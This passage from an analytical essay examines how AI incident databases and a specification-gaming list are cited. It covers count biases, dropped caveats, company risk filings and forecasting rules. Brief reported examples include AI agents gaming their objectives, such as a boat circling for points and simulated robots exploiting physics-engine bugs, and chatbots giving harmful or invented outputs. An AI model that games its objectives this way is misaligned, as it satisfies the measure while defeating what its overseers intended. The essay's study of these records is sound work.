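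Trout and colleagues call the validity of their incident index weak because it mixes actual harm, attempts that a company blocked, and untested legal claims. They conclude only that usage is growing much faster than incidents. The index also gives every incident in a series the same weight, so an airline chatbot that invents a refund policy counts as much as a chatbot that contributes to a death, even though Trout and colleagues think the worst losses per incident are getting larger.

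### Comparing companies

Incident counts are even harder to compare between companies than between years, because exposure and press coverage can differ much more between companies. In their guide to the AIID, Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to use incident counts to compare systems' safety unless they have a sound measure of exposure and explain clearly how coverage is biased. McGregor is also an author of the monitoring framework, the public-health study and the insurance report, so the similar cautions in all four are not independent.

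Suppose a catalog lists 40 incidents for a company with 200 million users and 10 for a rival with 20 million. By raw count the larger company looks four times as dangerous, but the rival has 2.5 times as many recorded incidents per user. If journalists are also three times as likely to report a failure by the larger company, the rival's true rate per user is 7.5 times the larger company's. Adjusting only for the number of users would rank the two companies correctly but understate the ratio between their rates by a factor of three.

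Atherton and McGregor point out that a system named in 2022 may be technically quite different from one with the same name in 2026, so a company's total can include failures of models it no longer offers.

Even when reporting is mandatory, crash counts from different companies are not directly comparable. NHTSA warns that a carmaker whose vehicles automatically send crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. This mainly affects driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, where the company that monitors its vehicles most closely can have the worst record.

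## How research, forecasting and policy use the catalogs

Atherton and McGregor's warnings about incident counts appear in a guide for editors and researchers. Most people see the counts in an annual report, policy paper or news story, whose writer has chosen which warnings to keep. Whether the use is sound depends mainly on the claim. A catalog alone can show that a kind of failure exists, but claims that the failure is common or spreading need checks from outside the catalog.

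### How 362 incidents reached the press

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, says in its highlights that "documented AI incidents continued to rise", and gives the AIID's figures of 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. This is accurate because it refers to documented incidents. Four pages later, Stanford HAI explains that human editors add incidents slowly, that coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases, and that less accessible regions may be under-represented. It praises the AIID's "reliability and stable incident records" in one footnote, but warns in the next that the totals keep changing, including those for past years.

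These caveats help explain why the count is too low. To interpret a trend, though, readers most need to know whether the AIID now catches a larger share of incidents than it used to, and the caveats don't cover that.

The same chapter has evidence that doesn't depend on journalists. In a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and McKinsey, 8 percent of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, while the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 percent. Stanford HAI interprets this as an increase in the number of incidents. But 28 percent of the affected organisations in 2024 and 21 percent in 2025 belong to neither group, and if they had six or more incidents each, the average could have moved either way. Leaders can also only report incidents they noticed, and nobody in China took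 part. Still, the highlights should have included the unchanged 8 percent alongside the incident count.

Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter repeats the highlight, and news sites took it from that page. AI News reported the figures as documented incidents and named the database. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* adds a cause, describing the increase as "reflecting a broader presence of these systems in real-world settings". Wider use probably explains part of the increase, but the AIID does not measure use. CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says the curve "is not an artefact of expanded media attention", but Atherton, who edits the database, had told Booth four months earlier that media attention accounts for part of the increase.

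CloudTweaks is a minor outlet, and one blog post does little damage. A news article can keep the caveats and stay readable. Booth put them in the second paragraph of the TIME article, right after the figures, and included Atherton's remark that all the world's reporting captures only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

The word "alleged" can disappear when others describe incident data. The AIID defines an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm, but Stanford HAI describes the database as a collection of "documented cases where AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm". Our World in Data (2026), which republishes the series, describes "reported incidents where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm". *Whose Risks Count?* opens with more than 9,000 incidents in which AI systems "directly or indirectly caused harm". An untested accusation in a lawsuit therefore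 enters the AIID as an allegation but is presented to chart readers as something AI did, even though nobody changed the numbers.

The count itself can also differ. TechRound reported an analysis of the AIID by the news site Cybernews, which counted 346 incidents for 2025. That is 48 percent more than the 233 for the year before, rather than 55 percent more. Both counts may have been right when they were made. According to TechRound, 179 of the 346 incidents involved fake audio, video or images, and deception appeared more often than technical faults. That pattern holds for the entries but may not hold for AI failures in general, because a fake video has to reach an audience to work, so journalists are far more likely to come across one than a scoring error inside a bank.

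### Rising, stable and falling at once

The OECD has described the incident trend in its monitor, AIM, in three ways. In a January 2026 presentation in Singapore, OECD (2026) reported that the absolute number of incidents was increasing but that the "relative incidence rate", measured against all the AI-related events the system detects, was stable. On the monitor's page, the OECD writes that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news".

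These statements can all be true, depending on the period and what the denominator includes. Suppose the monitor records 200 incidents among 10,000 AI events in one month and 400 incidents in a later month. The count has doubled, but the share is still 2 percent if the later month had 20,000 AI events, and it has dropped to 1.6 percent if that month had 25,000.

The OECD's "incidence rate" is poorly named. In medicine, the term means new cases divided by the number of people at risk, or by the time they spent at risk, whereas the OECD divides by events in the news. A reader used to the medical meaning could conclude that AI is no more dangerous per use than before, which a share of the news cannot show. The OECD also says in the abstract of its paper on media trends that the paper offers insight into the "types, frequency, and impact" of AI harms. But the paper analyzes proportions of media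 coverage, which are useful for studying attention but a poor guide to how often harms occur.

Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket*, which summarizes a graphic that the data company Statista made from the monitor, omits both denominators. It describes a "staggering boom" in incidents involving AI content, from about 50 a month in early 2020 to nearly 500 by January 2026, though it does keep the word "media-reported". The last figure is odd because Stanford HAI gives 435 incidents of every kind for that month. The graphic may include hazards or use a later version of the data, but the summary doesn't explain the difference.

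On 5 December 2026 the OECD monitor's page listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. Of the first 17 entries, all from that day and the day before, the software had classed six as incidents and 11 as hazards. Three of the six incidents concern one event each: a student who cheated in exams in South Korea, an attempted romance scam in Taiwan and a copied dress design in Vietnam. The other three are about a surge in phishing in Hungary, yearly losses to AI-enabled crime in Brazil, and new Chinese rules on insider trading. The hazards include a warning from Bill Gates to the US Congress and two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. Two days of entries are not a representative sample, but they are enough to show that nobody should quote the total as a number of harms.

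### A trend the argument did not need

Proposals for how governments should collect incident reports are among the more influential kinds of document in this area. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, begins with the claim that AI incidents "have been occurring with growing frequency". The evidence given is a chart of the AIID's cumulative total by year.

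A cumulative total can't fall, even when new entries become rarer. If a database gained 100 incidents in its first year, 60 in its second and 30 in its third, the chart would climb from 100 to 160 to 190. A steepening curve does show that yearly entries are growing, but more entries don't necessarily mean more incidents. Dixon and Frase also describe rapid growth since 2010, but they say the database started in 2018 and opened to the public in 2020, so contributors had to look for the 2010 incidents years later.

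They point out "noticeable gaps" in the data, because nothing ensures that volunteers submit every incident. They use these gaps to argue that companies should have to report certain incidents to an independent body, that others should be able to do so voluntarily, and that the public should be able to report as well. They also cite American healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared.

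The proposal depends on two premises, that serious incidents happen and that existing records are too patchy to count them. The AIID is good evidence for both. The paper opens with the claim that incidents are becoming more frequent, which may well be true but has less support than anything else in the paper. The proposal hardly depends on this claim, and if existing records were good enough to settle it, the case for new ones would be weaker.

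The OECD used the catalogs more modestly when it designed a common form for incident reports. According to the OECD's article on the framework, its staff studied four resources, including the AIID and AIM, and found 88 criteria for describing an incident or the system involved. They cut these to 29, seven of them mandatory. Seeing many different incidents helps in deciding what a form should ask, much more than knowing how often each kind occurs. Bias could still have affected which criteria were kept, since frequency was one reason for keeping a criterion, and a detail that journalists seldom mention may have looked unimportant.

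### Three studies of the same three databases

Researchers face the same choice about what to claim. Three studies from 2026 combine the AIID, AIAAIC's repository and AIM. *Whose Risks Count?* compares incidents with what companies told investors, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* examines incidents involving children. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classify how companies, courts and others respond to incidents.

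| | *Whose Risks Count?* | *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Popchanovska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records collected | 9,001 | 1,331 | 9,705 |
| Records behind the main result | 1,901 | 1,331 | 6,893 |
| Share of collected records from AIM | 68%, counting those found only there | 86% | 72% |
| Duplicates across databases | Merged | Excluded, though related events may remain | Left in |
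| Main kind of claim | What share of recorded incidents companies had warned about | Which harms are most frequent in the records | Which responses exist, and their share of the records |

All three studies rely mostly on AIM. If its software misclassifies a type of story, the error can appear in all three, so agreement between them would not be independent confirmation.

**Company filings.** Companies registered with the US securities regulator must describe material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* examines whether these descriptions cover the harms that AI systems later cause. Of its 9,001 incidents, 2,230 involved a registered company, and 1,901 of those had usable filings from before and after the event. A language model sorted both the incidents and the relevant filing passages into the same 24 types of risk.

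Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how the matching works. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, Alphabet had warned of that type of risk in its filings before the incident, and it did so again afterwards. When changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, Alphabet mentioned no matching risk in either filing.

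| Did the filings mention the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings covered 67 percent of "system failures", such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2 percent of "social system harms", such as disinformation, damage to the supply of public information and concentration of power. The researchers conclude that filings record the risks companies face and mostly leave out harms to everyone else.

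The headline figure of one half depends on which incidents the databases contain. Of the 1,901 incidents, 169 are social system harms. If the databases had recorded three times as many of these, with the same share never disclosed, the overall figure would be 57 percent, and with ten times as many it would be 71 percent. The figure also depends on how strict the matching is. Using seven broad domains of risk instead of 24 types leaves 42 percent of incidents without a match, and counting a warning about any AI harm as a match leaves 26 percent.

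The contrast between the two groups is much more reliable, because a shortage of social harms in the databases would not by itself change the share of them that companies disclosed. Among the 13 companies with both kinds of incident, the gap in earlier disclosure was still 52 percentage points, compared with 61 overall. The researchers also shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in a given year. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 29 percent of social system harms, but they actually warned of 1 percent.

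The study also reports that the share of incidents that filings never covered fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. A change in what the databases record could explain part of the drop. But the share also fell among system failures alone, from 61 percent in 2016–19 to 19 percent in 2024–26, so companies probably did start to disclose more.

The abstract gives the one-half figure without mentioning that the incidents come largely from the news, a caveat that appears in the limitations near the end. In the discussion, the researchers also write that social system harms "occur about as often as" incidents of false or misleading information, but they know only that the databases record the two about equally often.

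*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* is more careful on this point and defines "prevalence" as frequency within its collection of incidents. The largest groups of harm to individual children were harms to dignity and identity (475 incidents) and psychological harms (409). Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together made up 447 incidents, a third of the total. The paper states that this ranking does not show that sexualisation outweighs, for example, emotional dependence on a chatbot.

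They also assigned each incident one main cause. The most common was failure in how people deployed, governed or used a system (779 incidents), followed by deliberate or other misuse (297), failure of the model itself (196) and mishandled data (59). In the abstract, the researchers present this as a contrast between deployment and "model defects", but they treat findings about causes as provisional because coders agreed on them only moderately.

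The abstract keeps much of the caution, referring to "public reporting" and to what is "most often documented for children". The title goes further than the data support. None of the coded fields records a system's benchmark score, so the study can't tell how many of these systems were "safe by benchmark". The researchers make a reasonable point and support it with examples, but they did not measure it.

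The abstract also reports that harm to one child is "frequently linked to population-level harm". Coders were supposed to give every incident one code for harm to individuals and one for harm to the wider population, and 1,329 of the 1,331 incidents received the second code, so a frequent link was almost guaranteed. The specific pairs of codes are more informative. For example, fake sexual images of a classmate are usually paired with toxic content circulating in the whole school.

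The study ends with five priorities for policymakers, including checks that a real person has consented before a system produces an altered image of them. One case in the study is enough to support this recommendation. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard aimed at its users could have protected them. But to rank the five priorities, a government would want to know how many children each harm affects, and it can't learn that from the collection.

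Popchanovska and colleagues extended a scheme for reducing AI risks, compiled at MIT from 13 published frameworks, after finding that it had no separate place for much of what people reportedly did in response to real incidents. They added four categories: restricting or withdrawing a product, legal and regulatory action, financial remedies, and denial. They also added two subcategories to the existing categories, one for investigating incidents and one for training and support. Together, these additions account for 37 percent of the labels in each of the AIID and AIAAIC, and 42 percent in AIM.

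Leaving in the duplicates does little harm here. One genuine denial is enough to show that denial is a kind of response, and the percentages are mostly unaffected because the researchers calculated them separately for each database. But agreement among the three databases is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the incidents behind their figures are the same.

A bigger problem is that each entry is represented by only the first article linked. The first article about a failure often appears before anybody has responded, and a fine, recall or lawsuit may come a year later. The model found no response for 2,803 of the 9,705 entries, but many of those probably did get one eventually.

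Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. They write that their collection is "not a census" of what organisations do in private, and in their abstract they describe the new responses as common "in media-reported AI incidents", which are all that the data cover. Their headline claim stays closest to its data of the three studies, even though their records are the least processed.

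They also measured how caveats get lost, which few researchers do. A second model compared 375 extracted statements with the original articles and judged 50 statements (13 percent) unfaithful. Most of the 50 had dropped a hedge or an attribution. For example, if an article reports that a company said it had removed some videos, the extracted statement might be that the company removed them.

### Citing the specification gaming list

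A careful writer can use Krakovna's list to reach the original cases, as Rudner and Toner (2021) do in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers. They mention the boat that went in circles, the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents' software and the simulated robots that exploited bugs in physics engines. They cite OpenAI's own post for the boat, and the anecdotes of Lehman and colleagues and a page by OpenAI for the others. They cite Krakovna's post only at the end of a note, for readers who want more examples.

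The evidence also supports their claim that gaming "has been observed repeatedly in research settings", since a handful of first-hand accounts is enough to establish it. They tell policymakers not to worry much about such cases, because people usually notice that a robot is exploiting its simulator long before anyone deploys it. They are more concerned about misspecified objectives that do damage slowly and at scale. One of their examples is a system that recommends whatever keeps people watching and so leads some of them to extremist content. Such cases are poorly suited to a list that people read partly for fun, so a policymaker who relied on the list alone would prepare for simulator exploits and overlook the slower, larger harms.

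The briefing shows that citing the originals takes very little extra work, because every entry in the list links to its source, but one briefing can't show what most writers do. Citing the originals matters most for the weakest entries. When a paper cites "Krakovna 2018" for the vacuum cleaner that drove backwards, readers can't tell from the citation that the evidence is a tweet from a pseudonymous account.

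### Forecasts and resolution rules

Forecasting questions that resolve on an incident count or a milestone list are hard to find, as are published forecasts that use such counts as base rates. The insurance index by Trout and colleagues comes close to such a forecast, but it describes past years. No well-documented dispute over such a forecasting question has come to light, so the problems below are expected rather than observed.

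Imagine a question written in early 2025: will the AIID record more than 350 incidents for the year? Using the 346 that Cybernews counted, the answer is no. Using the 362 in the AI Index, it is yes. Neither source made a mistake, so the people betting on the question would have nothing to settle it with except the wording of the rules. To be safe, the rules would have to fix:

- the snapshot, for example the first one published after 31 March of the following year
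- the date that counts, which could be when the harm happened, when somebody first reported it or when the incident got its number
- the treatment of issues, variants and later mergers or removals

Milestone lists need similar rules. A question on whether a language model would solve an open Erdős problem by itself before the end of 2025 could have resolved as "yes" when Barreto posted the proof for Problem 333, and would have had to be reversed within hours. Waiting a few weeks before resolving the question, or using a fixed list of problems like FrontierMath Erdős, would avoid most such reversals.

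Forecasters who use a count as a base rate also have to decide what they are forecasting, and they can legitimately forecast the database's own count. If the number of incidents grew by 55 percent again, the AIID would record about 562 for 2026. Projecting from its recent pace is also reasonable and gives a lower figure. The AIID issued 365 new incident numbers in the nine months to July 2026, or about 487 a year, and some of those belong to earlier years. A better forecast would probably have to account for which country's newspapers Atherton plans to search after Kosovo's.

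None of this helps predict harm. A forecaster would need to estimate exposure, the harm rate and the inclusion probability separately, and would then have little further use for the count. An entry can still improve a forecast by showing that something is possible. For example, the first documented case of a chatbot's invented citations getting past a lawyer and into a court filing settled whether this could happen, so people can now reasonably disagree only about how often it does.

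Relying on a catalog without checking its labels has already caused one serious error in forecasting research, when Armstrong and Sotala misread a column of their own dataset.

### The case for using imperfect records

Defenders of the catalogs usually argue that nothing better is available to the public. Atherton told Booth that news remains one of the best public sources on AI's harms for now, and that "without tracking failures, we can't fix them". The researchers who studied children's incidents acknowledge that the method has well-known gaps, but say it bases a list of harms on observed failures, when the alternative is often to imagine them.

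Richards and colleagues accept that the AI Incident Database (AIID) has fallen short of its original aim of doing for AI what accident records did for aviation. Aviation investigators publish detailed findings on causes, while a news article rarely contains enough detail for an engineer to avoid the same mistake. They contrast the database with Carl Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae was able to identify 24 sources of risk from that crash because regulators had investigated it and published their findings.

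News articles are better evidence of how people react, and Richards and colleagues use them for that. They found that major technology companies which had both built and deployed a system seldom responded formally to an incident, even though everyone knew who was responsible. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, seemed to provoke the strongest demand for new laws. They also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by an AI system get more substantial responses than harmed individual users do. They concede that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics and that the patterns may not hold for AI incidents in general.

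This is a fair use of such records, because each pattern can become a hypothesis to test on better data. A researcher could test the last one, for instance, by using a company's complaints records to compare how it treated business customers and private users with similar problems. If the pattern disappeared, it probably showed up in the catalog because journalists tend to write about organisations that fight back.

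The catalogs also serve as warnings and teaching material. Richards and colleagues cite a study in which students on an undergraduate machine learning course worked with the AIID and came away with a better understanding of AI harms and a stronger sense of urgency. In an earlier roundup, Atherton described deepfake fraud as a default business model, and according to the AI Incident Database (2026), The Guardian took up this analysis in a February 2026 article on industrialised deepfake fraud. A reader who learns that criminals can clone a relative's voice can agree on a family password without knowing how many families are affected. Urgency is harder to justify from a list, though, because students who read several hundred failures and no successes may come to think that failure is the normal result.

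Whether a catalog is the best available source depends on the question, so people should check each time. The federal register is better for crashes of automated vehicles, and the AI Index had its own survey for incidents inside companies. Even where a catalog is the best source, it may not be good enough, as Mengesha and colleagues found when they looked for a trend in AI-enabled attacks on banks.

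It is not known how often people claim more from the catalogs than the records support. Richards and colleagues review earlier research that used the AIID, but they do not count how many studies mistook entries for events. The cases here are illustrations rather than a sample, because they came from a search for documents that left out the caveats. To estimate the rate, somebody could draw a random sample of the papers and articles that cite an incident count, and record what each one claims, what it checked and where it put the caveat.
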